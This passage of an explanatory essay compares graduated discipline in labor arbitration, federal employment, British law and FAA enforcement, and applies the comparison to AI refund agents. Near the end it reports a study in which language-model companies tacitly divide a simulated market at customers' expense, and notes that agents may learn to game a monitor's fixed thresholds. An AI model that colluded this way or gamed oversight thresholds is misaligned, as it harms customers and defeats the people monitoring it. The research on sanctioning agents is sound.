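| Long service | 106 | 23% |
| No serious harm | 65 | 14% |
| Worker acted in good faith | 59 | 13% |
| Rehabilitation, for example from addiction | 49 | 11% |
| Provocation | 22 | 5% |
| Other | 84 | 19% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that these figures support the common belief that most arbitrators require progressive discipline. The table alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it counts the decisions in which a skipped step helped the worker but not those in which the employer skipped a step and won anyway.

 

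*Disparate Treatment in Labor Arbitration* (Dell'Omo and Jones, 1990) comes closer to a test, although its sample of 192 published awards is small. It studied cases in which unions complained of unequal treatment. Arbitrators upheld the penalty in 13 of the 14 cases where they noted that the employer had used progressive discipline, but in only one of the nine where the employer had not, a case of drug possession. The paper's breakdown accounts for only seven of those nine. Together, the studies suggest that skipping a step badly weakens the employer's case, and that arbitrators often respond by reducing the penalty instead of canceling it.

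The reasons arbitrators give may not be the ones that decide cases. In Dell'Omo and Jones's sample, arbitrators reduced or overturned the penalty in all 20 cases where they mentioned long service. But an arbitrator who already wants to be lenient has a reason to mention long service. Bognanno and colleagues compared dismissed workers by their actual years of service, whether or not the arbitrator mentioned them, and found no significant effect on the outcome. They couldn't adjust for the workers' earlier offenses, which might hide a real effect.

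The standard of proof mattered more. In 86% of dismissal cases, the arbitrator either required only that the employer's account be more likely true than not or named no standard. Arbitrators who required clear and convincing evidence were about 20 percentage points less likely to uphold a dismissal. A stricter standard protects innocent workers but also returns more guilty ones to their jobs.

### Treating like cases alike

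An employer can treat workers unequally by ignoring a rule and then suddenly enforcing it against one person, or by punishing two people differently for the same offense. Dell'Omo and Jones found that arbitrators accepted the first complaint in 88 of 119 cases and the second in 146 of 162. Arbitrators still upheld the discipline in 17 of those 88 cases and 45 of those 146, mostly because the union had compared its member with someone whose case was different.

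Arbitrators accepted some reasons for treating workers differently. They upheld the discipline in five of six cases where the employer cited safety, and in all three where it had held back from punishing some workers to help a police investigation. They disagreed about whether an employer may punish only some of the guilty workers because dismissing them all would disrupt production.

In 12 cases, a company tried to establish a rule or revive one it had let lapse, and the discipline was upheld in only one. In ten of the other 11, the deciding factor was that the company had not properly told workers about the change.

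Arbitrators also considered how workers responded to criticism, reducing the penalty in all three cases where the worker was receptive and upholding it in all five where he wasn't. A worker's receptiveness is some evidence of his future conduct, though a frightened or clever worker can fake it. An AI agent will usually accept criticism politely, which is poor evidence of how it will handle its next refund.

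### A refund clerk's case

Dana, a hypothetical clerk, issues refunds for a unionized store and earns $200 a day. Her contract provides for an oral warning, a written warning, a three-day suspension and then dismissal. Warnings lapse after 12 months.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 10, 2025 | Dana refunds $80 without checking the receipt and gets an oral warning |
| April 3, 2025 | She does it again, for $120, and gets a written warning |
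| September 15, 2025 | She refunds $400 without a receipt, and the manager dismisses her |
| September 22, 2025 | Her union files a grievance, a formal complaint that the company broke the contract |
| October 20, 2025 | The company rejects the grievance at its last internal stage, and the union asks for arbitration |
| March 10, 2026 | The arbitrator hears both sides |
| May 15, 2026 | The arbitrator issues the award |

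At the hearing, the company has to prove its case. It presents both warnings to show that Dana knew the rule, and argues that a $400 loss was too serious for a suspension. The union doesn't deny the refund, but points out that the manager skipped the suspension step and that another clerk with two warnings got only a suspension for a $350 refund. The arbitrator decides that Dana deserved discipline but not dismissal, and gives her the job back.

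The arbitrator still has to decide how much of her eight months' lost pay Dana should recover, out of about $32,000 for 160 working days. If he replaces the dismissal with the contract's three-day suspension, she loses $600 and the company owes her $31,400. He may also order the company to deduct what she earned elsewhere in the meantime, as arbitrators did in 47% of the back-pay awards that Bognanno and colleagues studied. If he reinstates her without back pay, she loses the full $32,000, about 53 times the cost of the suspension.

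Of the 1,432 dismissed workers in the Minnesota data, 283 got their jobs back with full back pay, 149 with part of it and 240 with none. Those 240 went without pay for 8.7 months on average, which Cooper and colleagues estimate was 35 times as long as a typical suspension by an employer. Employers object to reinstatement without back pay because they think a worker who deserves to lose months of pay shouldn't come back at all, while unions think a worker who didn't deserve dismissal should get the back pay.

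Both complaints have some force, because the size of the penalty depends on how long the hearing took as well as on what the worker did. Workers also seem less likely to return when cases are slow. Arbitrators reinstated 49% of workers when the award came ten to 12 months after the dismissal, but 34% when it took two years or more. A long wait may make arbitrators reluctant to send someone back, or the slow cases may have differed in other ways.

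An employer can reduce the harm from mistaken discipline by suspending a worker while it investigates and paying her for the lost time if she is cleared. UMass recommends this when the employer has to act at once. A deployer that stops an agent from issuing refunds during an investigation doesn't owe the agent back pay.

### What the ladder does for the worker and for the employer

Dana learned from her two warnings that the store enforced its rule about receipts, and she had two chances to change before she lost anything. By warning her first, the store also treated her with some dignity, as someone who could do the job properly once she knew what was wrong. The warnings also gave the store dated documents that it could show to an arbitrator.

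A manager can serve one of these purposes and neglect another. One who has already decided to dismiss Dana may write warnings only to complete her file, and she will probably notice. Another may talk with her for an hour, find out that the receipt scanner often fails, and never write anything down. The second manager has done more to prevent wrong refunds but will have a harder time defending a dismissal later. The record's usefulness to the store doesn't depend on Dana's state of mind, because it would still be useful if she ignored every warning.

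Last-chance agreements mostly benefit the employer. They give a fired worker the job back on the condition that another offense can end it. According to *Steward's Corner*, a guide from the union reform group Teamsters for a Democratic Union, just cause then no longer applies and the employer doesn't have to use progressive discipline. If the case reaches an arbitrator, the employer generally has to prove only that the offense happened and that the worker had no reasonable excuse.

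Arbitrators upheld 72% of dismissals under last-chance agreements and about half of other dismissals. Bognanno and colleagues found a gap of 22 percentage points even after adjusting for the type of offense, the arbitrator and other factors. In a comment published with the study by Cooper and colleagues, the labor relations professor Nels Nelson noted that arbitrators found at least some misconduct in 89% of cases with a last-chance agreement and 78% of those without one. He found this odd because an old offense shouldn't affect whether a new one happened.

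Arbitrators may be more willing to believe an accusation against a worker with a bad record. Employers may also watch such workers more closely and collect better evidence. A reviewer who checks an agent's disputed refunds could avoid the first problem by deciding whether each refund was wrong before looking at the agent's record.

### Federal employees and the Douglas factors

US federal employees can appeal a dismissal or a long suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the board listed 12 factors for judging whether a penalty was reasonable. They include the seriousness of the offense, the worker's record, consistency with penalties given to others, and the worker's potential for rehabilitation.

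| Subject | Douglas factors |
|---|---|
| The offense | Its seriousness; the publicity it attracted; how clearly the employee knew the rule; mitigating circumstances |
| The worker | Type of job; past discipline; past work record, including length of service |
| Consistency | Penalties for similar offenses by others; the agency's table of penalties |
| The future | Effect on the employee's work and the supervisor's trust; potential for rehabilitation; whether a lighter sanction would be enough |

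The Douglas factors don't require an agency to begin with a warning, but under the last factor the agency must consider whether something milder than dismissal would work. The closest thing to a published ladder is an agency's table of penalties, which typically gives a range for a first, second and third offense. In 2018 President Trump ordered that supervisors shouldn't have to use progressive discipline, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

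MSPB's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026) drops the requirement that the board consider all 12 factors in appeals filed from October 5, 2026. The board will instead ask whether a penalty is "within the tolerable limits of reasonableness" in light of all the circumstances. Employees can still raise any relevant factor, but the board will presume that a penalty is reasonable if it is no harsher than the maximum reasonable one, according to FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals* (2026). The board can reduce a harsher penalty only to that maximum. Arbitrators in Minnesota seem to have relied more on their own sense of fairness.

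In Federal News Network's *Three proposed changes to the process to remove federal employees* (2026), Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, argued that the old review was mechanical. He said managers lost on a "foot-fault" because they hadn't documented each factor in enough detail. Opponents told the board that courts had not required agencies to discuss every factor, and warned that managers would no longer have to explain why they chose removal over a warning or a suspension. If the opponents are right about the courts, the change solves a smaller problem than Kupor described and removes a shared list that made penalties easier to compare.

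OPM has also proposed setting a default of 30 days for performance improvement plans, according to its summary, and eliminating the tables of penalties, according to comments that the board describes. Because performance improvement plans deal with poor work rather than misconduct, they are arguably a closer model for an error-prone agent than a warning is. A separate OPM rule from February 2026 removes some policy-related positions from the usual procedures and appeals. Milder steps are therefore one consideration among many in current federal policy, and for some employees no outside body will check whether the agency considered them.

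### Warnings that lapse in Britain

British law protects most employees against unfair dismissal whether or not they have a union. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, publishes a code of practice that employment tribunals take into account. Employers should tell a worker how long a warning will last. Acas guidance suggests six months for a first written warning and 12 months for a final one. Points on a German driving record also last longer for more serious offences.

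Under those limits, Dana's written warning of April 3 would have lapsed on October 3, 18 days after her $400 refund. The store could have given her a final written warning for the refund. If she had made the same mistake three weeks later, the store would normally have had to start again. A clerk who makes one mistake every seven months would never get past the first written warning, like the German driver whose old points expire as fast as new ones arrive.

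### Does discipline change conduct?

We can't answer this question from the Minnesota decisions, because they end with the arbitrator's award. Tracking the reinstated workers would help, but the results would be easy to misread. Arbitrators presumably reinstate the workers they expect to behave, some of those workers never return, and a supervisor who lost the case may watch those who do return more closely than other employees.

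The two follow-up studies described here each cover a single company, so their evidence is thin. In *Employee Discharge and Reinstatement*, Bamberger and Donahue (1999) analyzed 15 years of last-chance agreements at a manufacturer. The more agreements the company signed in one year, the higher its dismissal rate in later years. They interpret this as moral hazard, in which workers who have seen colleagues get their jobs back have less reason to fear dismissal and so take more risks.

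That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the pattern. Supervisors may dismiss people more readily when they know that dismissal isn't final, and workers on last-chance agreements are easier to dismiss the next time. Bamberger and Donahue also found that the agreements appeared to work best for workers most susceptible to shaming. If so, part of the agreements' effect depends on workers caring what others think of them.

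A second study, *Should Employees Be Given Second Chances?*, compared two sites of one manufacturer for six months. Workers at both sites had contracts that penalized poor performance, but only one site's contracts included a second chance. Performance was higher at that site, which the researchers attribute to workers' greater trust in managers and stronger sense of fairness. But with only two sites, the difference could also have come from a better manager or easier orders at one of them.

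The two results don't necessarily conflict. At the two-site manufacturer, every worker at one site knew about the second chance in advance, and it came before any penalty. A last-chance agreement comes after a dismissal, and other workers may learn from it that the company doesn't always carry out its threats. An employer could therefore offer a chance to improve early on and still strictly enforce the last step.

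Some companies have tried to remove the penalties from progressive discipline. John Huberman described the approach in *Discipline Without Punishment*, a 1964 article in the Harvard Business Review based on a Canadian plywood mill. In later versions, reminders replace the warnings, and a day of paid leave replaces the unpaid suspension. The worker spends the day deciding whether to follow the rules or quit, and the company dismisses him if he comes back and breaks them again.

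The worker loses no wages on the paid day off, so any improvement must have another cause. He may take the choice seriously because the company treated him as an adult, or he may simply realize that he is one step from dismissal. Much of the favorable evidence consists of before-and-after figures from companies that adopted the method, often presented by the managers and consultants who introduced it. These figures can't separate the effect of the paid day off from the effect of the new attention that managers gave to discipline at the same time.

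## FAA certificate actions and remedial training

Dana's store had to show an arbitrator that it had tried a milder penalty before dismissing her. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, often tries to fix the cause of a pilot's mistake without any penalty. Since 2015 it has encouraged inspectors to handle honest mistakes with counseling or training. It reserves fines and suspensions mainly for pilots who are reckless, break rules on purpose or don't correct the problem. The FAA calls a pilot's license a certificate, so suspending or revoking one is called a certificate action.

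FAA (2018), Order 2150.3C, sets the rules for choosing a response, and the agency has since amended it 13 times. The steps described here come from FAA (2022), the tenth amendment, which updated the whole order. The thirteenth amendment, in January 2026, removed most drone violations from this process.

### How an inspector chooses a response

A case often begins when an air traffic controller reports that a pilot didn't follow an instruction. An inspector collects evidence and, if it shows a violation, chooses among three responses.

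| Response | What the pilot gets | Formal finding of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance action | Counseling, training or a better procedure | No |
| Administrative action | A warning notice or a letter of correction | No |
| Legal enforcement action | A fine, a suspension or the loss of the certificate | Yes, if the case succeeds |

The inspector has to refer the case to the FAA's lawyers for legal enforcement if any of these conditions applies:

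- The pilot knowingly broke a rule.
- The pilot was reckless, meaning that he showed gross disregard for safety.
- The pilot failed to complete an agreed correction.
- The conduct created a serious safety risk, and the head of the responsible FAA office decides that nothing milder would be enough.
- A statute or regulation requires legal enforcement.

In unusual cases, senior managers can waive any of the first four conditions and take administrative action instead. They must explain to the lawyers in writing why legal enforcement would do no good and how the milder response will bring the pilot back into compliance immediately. A British driver who pleads hardship asks the court to consider how a ban would harm him or other people. The FAA's exception is a better model for a deployer because it depends on whether the penalty would achieve anything.

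If no condition applies, the inspector considers whether the pilot is willing and able to comply. A pilot can show willingness by acknowledging responsibility, speaking openly about what happened and promptly correcting the problem. He is able to comply if he has the time, money and equipment, and either has the necessary skill or can acquire it through training. Pilots who are unwilling, unable or uncooperative face administrative or legal enforcement action. For a refund agent, only the ability test is of much use, because the agent's apologies prove little about its willingness.

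Under the willingness test, a pilot who thinks the controller made the mistake has to choose between arguing his case and qualifying for the mildest response. Because a compliance action isn't a finding of violation, many innocent pilots will probably accept the training. But FAA staff consider earlier compliance actions when they decide how to respond to a new violation, so a false positive can still count against a pilot later.

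Under the order, FAA staff can still choose compliance action for repeated violations, but they are supposed to consider a progressive response. A violation counts as repeated if an inspector finds several breaches of similar rules in one inspection, finds the same breach again later, or traces different breaches to a common cause. Few driver or workplace systems use a common cause to identify repeated violations. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer on Monday and the wrong amount on Tuesday because of the same faulty tool, the errors would count as repeated under the FAA's definition.

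The order also requires the inspector to recommend legal enforcement if a pilot doesn't carry out the agreed correction, both for the original violation and for any later ones that the correction would have prevented. If the pilot carries it out without success, the inspector may try another correction, and if the problem persists, he has to decide whether the pilot is unwilling or unable to fix it. Germany's point system doesn't distinguish between these cases. Anna's next phone call would have added a point to her record whether she had skipped the driving course or attended every session.

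The next step is administrative action, which the FAA takes when the inspector concludes that compliance action won't solve the problem but the case doesn't call for legal enforcement. In a warning notice, the FAA describes the violation and asks the pilot to comply in future. It normally also invites the pilot to explain, and withdraws the notice if the explanation is good enough. A letter of correction records what the pilot has agreed to fix and by when.

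### Remedial training after a runway incursion

Ben, a hypothetical private pilot, commits a runway incursion by taxiing onto a runway without permission at an airport he doesn't know well. The dates and lessons in this example are invented, but the sequence follows the order.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 3, 2026 | The controller tells Ben to stop before a runway. He repeats the instruction correctly, then rolls over the line, and a landing plane has to abort its approach |
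| March 12 | An inspector notifies Ben of the investigation in writing and interviews him |
| March 20 | They agree on the cause and on a training plan, with a deadline of April 30 |
| April 4 | A flight instructor goes over runway signs, painted lines and taxi instructions with him |
| April 11 | Ben taxis around a busy airport with the instructor beside him |
| April 14 | The instructor sends the inspector a signed record |
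| April 17 | The inspector decides that the training has brought Ben back into compliance and closes the case |

The inspector has to document what Ben did, why it happened, what he will do about it, and whether he has done it and is now in compliance. The cause is the most important of these. Ben admits in the interview that he was typing a route into his GPS while the plane was moving, and that he wasn't sure what the painted lines meant. If the inspector had written only "pilot inattention", the instructor might have spent both lessons on signs. Because the inspector recorded both causes, Ben also practices entering the route before he starts to taxi.

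The aborted landing makes Ben's mistake look serious, but the same lapse on a quiet morning might have had no consequences. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, wanted inspectors to consider the outcome of a mistake, even an unintentional one, when they choose a response. The FAA rejected the suggestion, according to Broderick in *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*. Its position makes sense for training, since Ben needs the same lessons either way. But a bad outcome is sometimes the first sign that a mistake was more dangerous than anyone had thought. An agent's wrong refund of $20 may have the same cause as one of $5,000, and the deployer should fix that cause either way. But the $5,000 refund also shows that the spending limit was too high.

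Remedial courses hardly reduced drivers' crashes in randomized trials, and Ben's lessons could fail too. They seem more likely to work than a driving course, because the inspector chose them after finding out what Ben had done wrong, and Ben faces legal enforcement if he doesn't finish. Only a trial with pilots could confirm this.

### Calculating a suspension

If Ben had crossed the line on purpose because he was late, the inspector would have had to refer the case to the FAA's lawyers. Inspectors in most FAA offices used to propose the penalty too, but the lawyers have chosen it since September 2018, according to *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FAA officials told GAO that they wanted the agency to take a consistent position on penalties. The change also means that the inspector who investigated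 Ben would not choose how long to ground him.

The FAA's sanction tables give a range of suspension days for a violation, based on its severity and whether the pilot acted carelessly, recklessly or intentionally. Aggravating factors, such as earlier violations, raise the penalty, and mitigating factors, such as correcting the problem without being told to, lower it.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the range for Ben's deliberate crossing is 60 to 120 days. The lawyer starts in the middle, at 90 days, adds 15 because Ben has an earlier violation, and subtracts 10 because he has already paid for extra lessons, which makes the suspension 95 days. If Ben flies for fun twice a month, he misses about six flights. A professional pilot who earns $400 a day and works 15 days a month would lose about $19,000 under the same suspension.

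Anna could work out exactly when she would lose her license, but Ben can only estimate his penalty from the range. The FAA's tables are more like the tables of penalties that federal agencies use for their employees. They let the lawyer consider more facts, but they make the penalty harder to predict.

Cooperation matters at this stage too. According to National Law Review, Order 2150.3C added the FAA's policy of favoring correction to its penalty guidance, which had sometimes contradicted that policy. The FAA can also defer a suspension, telling the pilot that he will keep his certificate if he completes a correction by a deadline. If he does, he never stops flying, but the FAA still records a violation, which he can appeal.

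### Four measures with different purposes

The FAA can stop a pilot from flying for several reasons, and the reason determines when he may fly again.

| Measure | Purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term suspension | To deter violations | After a set number of days |
| Indefinite suspension | To keep a pilot from flying while the FAA doubts his qualifications or he refuses to cooperate | When he meets a condition, such as passing a test |
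| Re-examination | To find out whether he is competent | When he has taken the test |
| Revocation | To remove a pilot who isn't qualified | Never, but he can apply for a new certificate, usually after a year |

A fixed-term suspension also keeps the pilot from flying unsafely, but only while it lasts. After 95 days Ben gets his certificate back without having to show that he has improved. That makes sense if the suspension has taught him not to rush. It would make little sense for a refund agent, which would return with the same fault unless someone had fixed it.

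An indefinite suspension ends when the FAA has evidence that the pilot is qualified. If an inspector doubts that a pilot can land safely in a crosswind, for example, the FAA can require him to take a test and suspend his certificate until he passes. This translates much better to AI agents than a penalty that relies on fear, because a deployer can also test an agent after a fix.

The FAA bases revocation on a judgment about whether the pilot is qualified to hold a certificate. A pilot may lack technical skill, fail to meet a formal requirement such as a medical standard, or lack the care, judgment and responsibility that the certificate demands. FAA staff may address a lack of skill through training, but the agency's lawyers handle a lack of care, judgment or responsibility. For example, a pilot who falsifies a medical application generally loses all of his certificates, even if he flies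 superbly. The FAA must revoke certificates for some crimes, including certain drug offenses involving an aircraft.

A pilot whose certificate the FAA has revoked has to qualify again, although the flying experience he gained before the revocation still counts. Under British law, a new driver who loses the license after six points also has to pass the tests again. The one-year wait before a pilot can reapply is harder to justify as a check on competence than retesting is, since he could presumably retrain in less time. The wait may give him time to become more responsible, and it makes revocation severe enough to deter others.

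### Appeals and emergency orders

A pilot can appeal a suspension or revocation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. An administrative law judge hears the case first, and either side can then appeal to the full Board. After that, the pilot can go to federal court, but the FAA can do so only if it decides that the Board's ruling would significantly harm its work. An ordinary appeal puts the FAA's order on hold, so a pilot can usually keep flying until the Board decides.

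The FAA can issue an emergency order, which takes effect immediately, when safety requires it. It generally does this only if the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications, gives the FAA good reason to doubt them, or refuses to cooperate as the law requires. The pilot must also be in a position to use the certificate, so the FAA is unlikely to need an emergency order against one who is in prison.

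When the FAA issues an emergency order, the pilot has to hand over the certificate at once. He can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board against both the order and the FAA's claim that there is an emergency, but he can't fly in the meantime unless the Board rejects that claim. The Board has to decide the appeal within 60 days of the filing, unless the pilot gives up the faster procedure.

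This is a reasonable compromise between safety and fairness. The German driver who sued over his points also had to stop driving while the court considered his case, and Dana waited eight months for her arbitrator. A pilot the FAA wrongly grounds could lose two months of income, but he knows roughly how long the dispute can last.

Some form of the 60-day limit is worth copying for AI agents, because customers wait longer for refunds while a good agent is out of service. Without a deadline, the staff who suspended it have little reason to find out whether they were right.

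### The six-month limit and the pilot's record

Under the stale complaint rule, the FAA generally has to start a punitive certificate action within six months of the violation. It has two years for most fines. Ben crossed the line on March 3, so the FAA has until about September 3 to begin a suspension case. If he misses his April 30 training deadline, the inspector and the lawyers still have four months to start the case.

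A longer training plan could use up that time. If Ben had until September 15 to finish, he could do nothing and escape a suspension, because the limit would have passed by then. The order therefore requires inspectors to track the limit while a correction is under way. They can consult the lawyers about asking the pilot to agree to an extension.

Once it is too late for legal enforcement, the FAA can't issue a warning notice or a letter of correction either. The inspector still tells the pilot about the violation and asks him to comply. The time limit applies only to punishment, so a pilot can still lose his certificate over an old violation that shows he isn't qualified. This distinction is sensible because a penalty that arrives a year late is a weak deterrent and leaves the pilot to defend himself from memory, while a pilot who couldn't land safely last year may still be unable to.

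The stale complaint rule limits how long the FAA can wait before it acts, but proven violations don't expire under it the way points do under the German rules. The order's chapter on choosing a response sets no date after which an earlier compliance action or warning stops counting. FAA offices keep records of compliance actions for as long as the agency's retention policies require.

Findings of violation stay on a pilot's record much longer. Since 2010, federal law has required the FAA to keep a database of pilot records that airlines check before hiring. It includes summaries of legal enforcement actions that ended in a finding of violation, and the FAA must keep them until it learns that the pilot has died. Ben's training would therefore hurt his career far less than even a short suspension. A deferred suspension would also leave a finding on his record, even though it would never ground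 him.

### What the FAA knows about the results

GAO compared the four years before the 2015 policy with the four years after it. Administrative actions fell from more than 6,000 in 2012 to fewer than 2,000 in 2019, while legal enforcement actions fell only slightly. Compliance actions increased in the three FAA offices GAO examined. Training and counseling therefore seem to have replaced warning letters much more than they replaced suspensions.

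This shows that inspectors followed the new policy, but not that flying became safer, which the FAA couldn't show either. Of the eight offices that enforce safety rules, three had started to evaluate the policy's effects by 2020, two had not yet started, and three had no plans to. FAA officials generally believed, based on individual examples, that the policy was working. GAO (2004) had already found that the agency lacked the controls to measure how well its enforcement performed.

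GAO also interviewed officials in seven field offices, and those in six said the policy made it easier to get pilots and companies to cooperate. That is plausible, because a pilot who expects training has less reason to hide a mistake than one who expects a suspension. In the deterrence condition p × F > g, a heavier penalty F can lower the probability of detection p if it makes people conceal their errors. GAO warned that its interviews don't represent all inspectors.

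Better cooperation also makes the policy harder to evaluate. If pilots made 1,000 errors of some kind in a year and the FAA learned of 20% of them, it would record 200. If they made 750 under the new policy and the FAA learned of 40%, it would record 300, an increase of 50%, even though errors had fallen by a quarter.

GAO recommended that the FAA put someone in charge of the policy, collect data across its offices and evaluate the results. The FAA set up an executive council by 2021 and was collecting the data centrally again by 2022. In May 2025 it gave GAO documents showing that it had assessed the policy in each of the previous four years. GAO then closed the last of its three recommendations as implemented.

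The FAA reported the results of these assessments internally. One of the goals it measures is whether pilots and companies act to correct the violations that inspectors find, but a pilot can complete every lesson and still repeat the mistake. A better test would compare how often pilots repeat a violation after training with how often similar pilots did so after a warning letter. The sharp change in policy in 2015 would make this comparison possible if the FAA could account for the change in reporting.

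In a 2020 audit, the inspector general found other weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines. According to Broderick, the inspector general criticized the FAA for giving Southwest two years to carry out overdue inspections on some of its Boeing 737s. GAO cites another finding from the audit, that the FAA let the airline fly for nearly two years even though many of its planes didn't comply with weight and balance rules. In both cases, Southwest could keep flying planes with a known problem. A deployer would make the same mistake if it left an agent's full refund limit in place while engineers spent weeks looking for a fault.

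### Tougher rules for drones

The FAA has recently moved away from correction for drone pilots. It used to handle careless ones with compliance actions if they were willing and able to comply. Since January 2026, its staff have had to take legal enforcement action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or furthers another crime. The FAA explains in a Federal Register notice (2026) that most drone violations no longer qualify for compliance action. It cites an executive order by President Trump that calls for full enforcement, but gives no data on whether training had failed with drone pilots.

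Legal enforcement takes time, so in April 2026 the FAA added a faster procedure called DETER. It offers individuals who violate the drone rules for the first time a much smaller fine or a much shorter suspension. In return, the pilot must accept a finding of violation, give up the right to appeal, and pay the fine or hand over the certificate within ten days. The FAA decides where and when to make the offer, and it excludes cases such as armed drones, alcohol and drug offenses, and particularly egregious conduct. Nobody can use the procedure twice, so a second violation is likely to bring a heavier penalty.

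Quick penalties may well deter people better than slow ones. The canceled warning and the missing appeal are more worrying when the FAA gets a case wrong. Suppose a drone pilot who did nothing wrong can pay $500 now or contest a $1,500 fine. Contesting would cost him $600 in time and legal advice, and he thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. His expected cost of fighting is $600 + 0.2 × $1,500 = $900, so he pays the $500. Even if he were certain to win, paying would save him $100, unless he could recover his legal costs.

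The FAA would then have a finding of violation against an innocent person and would treat any later case as a second offense. It would also lose what an appeal would have shown about its mistakes. If most people accept the offer, a low number of appeals would be weak evidence of how often the FAA is right.

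## Experiments on whether AI agents respond to sanctions

An innocent drone pilot may pay a $500 fine because contesting it would cost him more. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty could influence an AI agent similarly. Kolt doubts it because agents do not value money or freedom by default. Kolt also warns that conventional enforcement may not suit agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

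The opposing view is that an agent needs only a goal to respond to sanctions. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. If a fine makes an agent's goal harder to reach, the agent should likewise avoid the fine, even without fear or regret. The two views are partly compatible, because a deployer can give an agent a goal that penalties interfere with.

### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

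In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the second view in a simulated market. Two companies, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over repeated rounds. Each model chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were instructed to maximize long-run profit and could not message each other.

Two companies can collude without talking if each sticks to one product and leaves the other to its rival. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the first company makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, its rival has the opposite costs, and each product's price is $100 minus half its total output. If the companies compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each company earns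 about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheap product, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800. Each company therefore gains about $356 a round from colluding, at the customers' expense.

The researchers ran the market 90 times with no rules against collusion and 90 times with a ban in every prompt on collusion, market division and cutting output to raise prices. The prompts with the ban also included a notice that someone might be monitoring the models' decisions. In another 90 runs, a program that used no language model checked output and market shares for signs of collusion and moved companies up and down an escalation ladder.

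| Step | What happens to the company | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It gets a notice, at no cost | The warning expires |
| Fine | It loses 35% of the round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, and at least $200 each time | Two clean rounds earn a credit, which can lower the fine by one step |
| Suspension | It makes nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

In the example, a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Under the deterrence condition p × F > g, that fine makes collusion unprofitable if the program catches the company in more than 56% of rounds. At the 100% rate, catching it in 20% of rounds is enough. This calculation treats each round separately and ignores suspension.

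Each run got a collusion score from 0 to 4, based on how far the companies' specialization and market shares departed from the competitive outcome. A score of 4 meant severe collusion, and concentration (the sum of the squared market shares) 80% above its competitive level was enough to receive it. The complete division of the market in the example would score 4, because concentration would be 86% above that level.

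| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The prohibition made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. With the prohibition, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini ran both companies and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both. The ladder lowered the average score in all six model pairings tested. If the ladder had made no difference, all six scores would have moved in the same direction only about once in 32 tries.

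The threat of penalties alone wasn't enough. Every notice mentioned possible penalties, yet the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The graduated sanctions seem to have worked mainly after companies had received a warning or paid a fine. Suspension contributed little because the program rejected 244 requests for it, finding that the collusion hadn't lasted long enough. Rejecting them was sensible in a market with two sellers, since suspending one gives the other a monopoly.

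Two of the signals that the program punished, specialization and concentration, were also the researchers' measures of collusion, so a company could improve its score by learning to stay just under the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The lower profits don't prove that customers gained, because fines account for part of the difference.

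### Why fines could work in this market

Money mattered to these agents because the fines reduced their profit, which the prompt told them to maximize. A refund agent usually has no profit account. A deployer could announce a $500 fine for every wrong refund, but the fine would have no bearing on the agent's task unless its instructions connected the two.

The agents could also learn from past rounds because the surrounding software gave each model up to 30 rounds of prices, output, profits and market shares, along with the model's own written plans and observations. A stateless refund agent would start each session with no record of any fines it had paid.

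Each model also received a notice every round with its company's current status. In one run with GPT-5 Mini, the round 25 notice listed a penalty rate of 100% of profits and total penalties so far of $3,028.20, along with advice to diversify and a note that two clean rounds would bring relief. The notices are partly correction, since they remind the agent what it did wrong and how to fix it, which the written prohibition did not do.

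Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no runs that kept the notices but removed the fines, so the fines may have mattered less than the advice. They also don't compare the ladder with a flat fine. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement with feedback can change what agents do, but not that penalties should rise step by step.

The agents also had less information about future sanctions than a German driver can find in the law. In the notices that the paper reproduces, a company under review learns that continued concerns will bring penalties, but it learns the rate only once it is in the penalty stage. The agents may therefore have reacted to the last fine more than they planned for the next one.

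### Punishment among models that stand in for people

Punishment failed when Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had language models play a public goods game, which economists designed to test whether people will pay for something that benefits the whole group. In each of ten rounds, four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6 overall.

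Human players usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time. In one version of the game, they can punish each other after seeing the contributions. A punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. In the human data that Teo uses, this option raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

Teo ran the same game with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. With punishment available, final-round contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Changing the word "punishment" to "deduction", "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference.

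Several other explanations could account for this apparent support for Kolt. Without punishment, the models still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the final round, so there was much less free-riding to deter than among people. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more also received more punishment, which is unlikely to encourage generosity. The software counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so some intended penalties never took effect.

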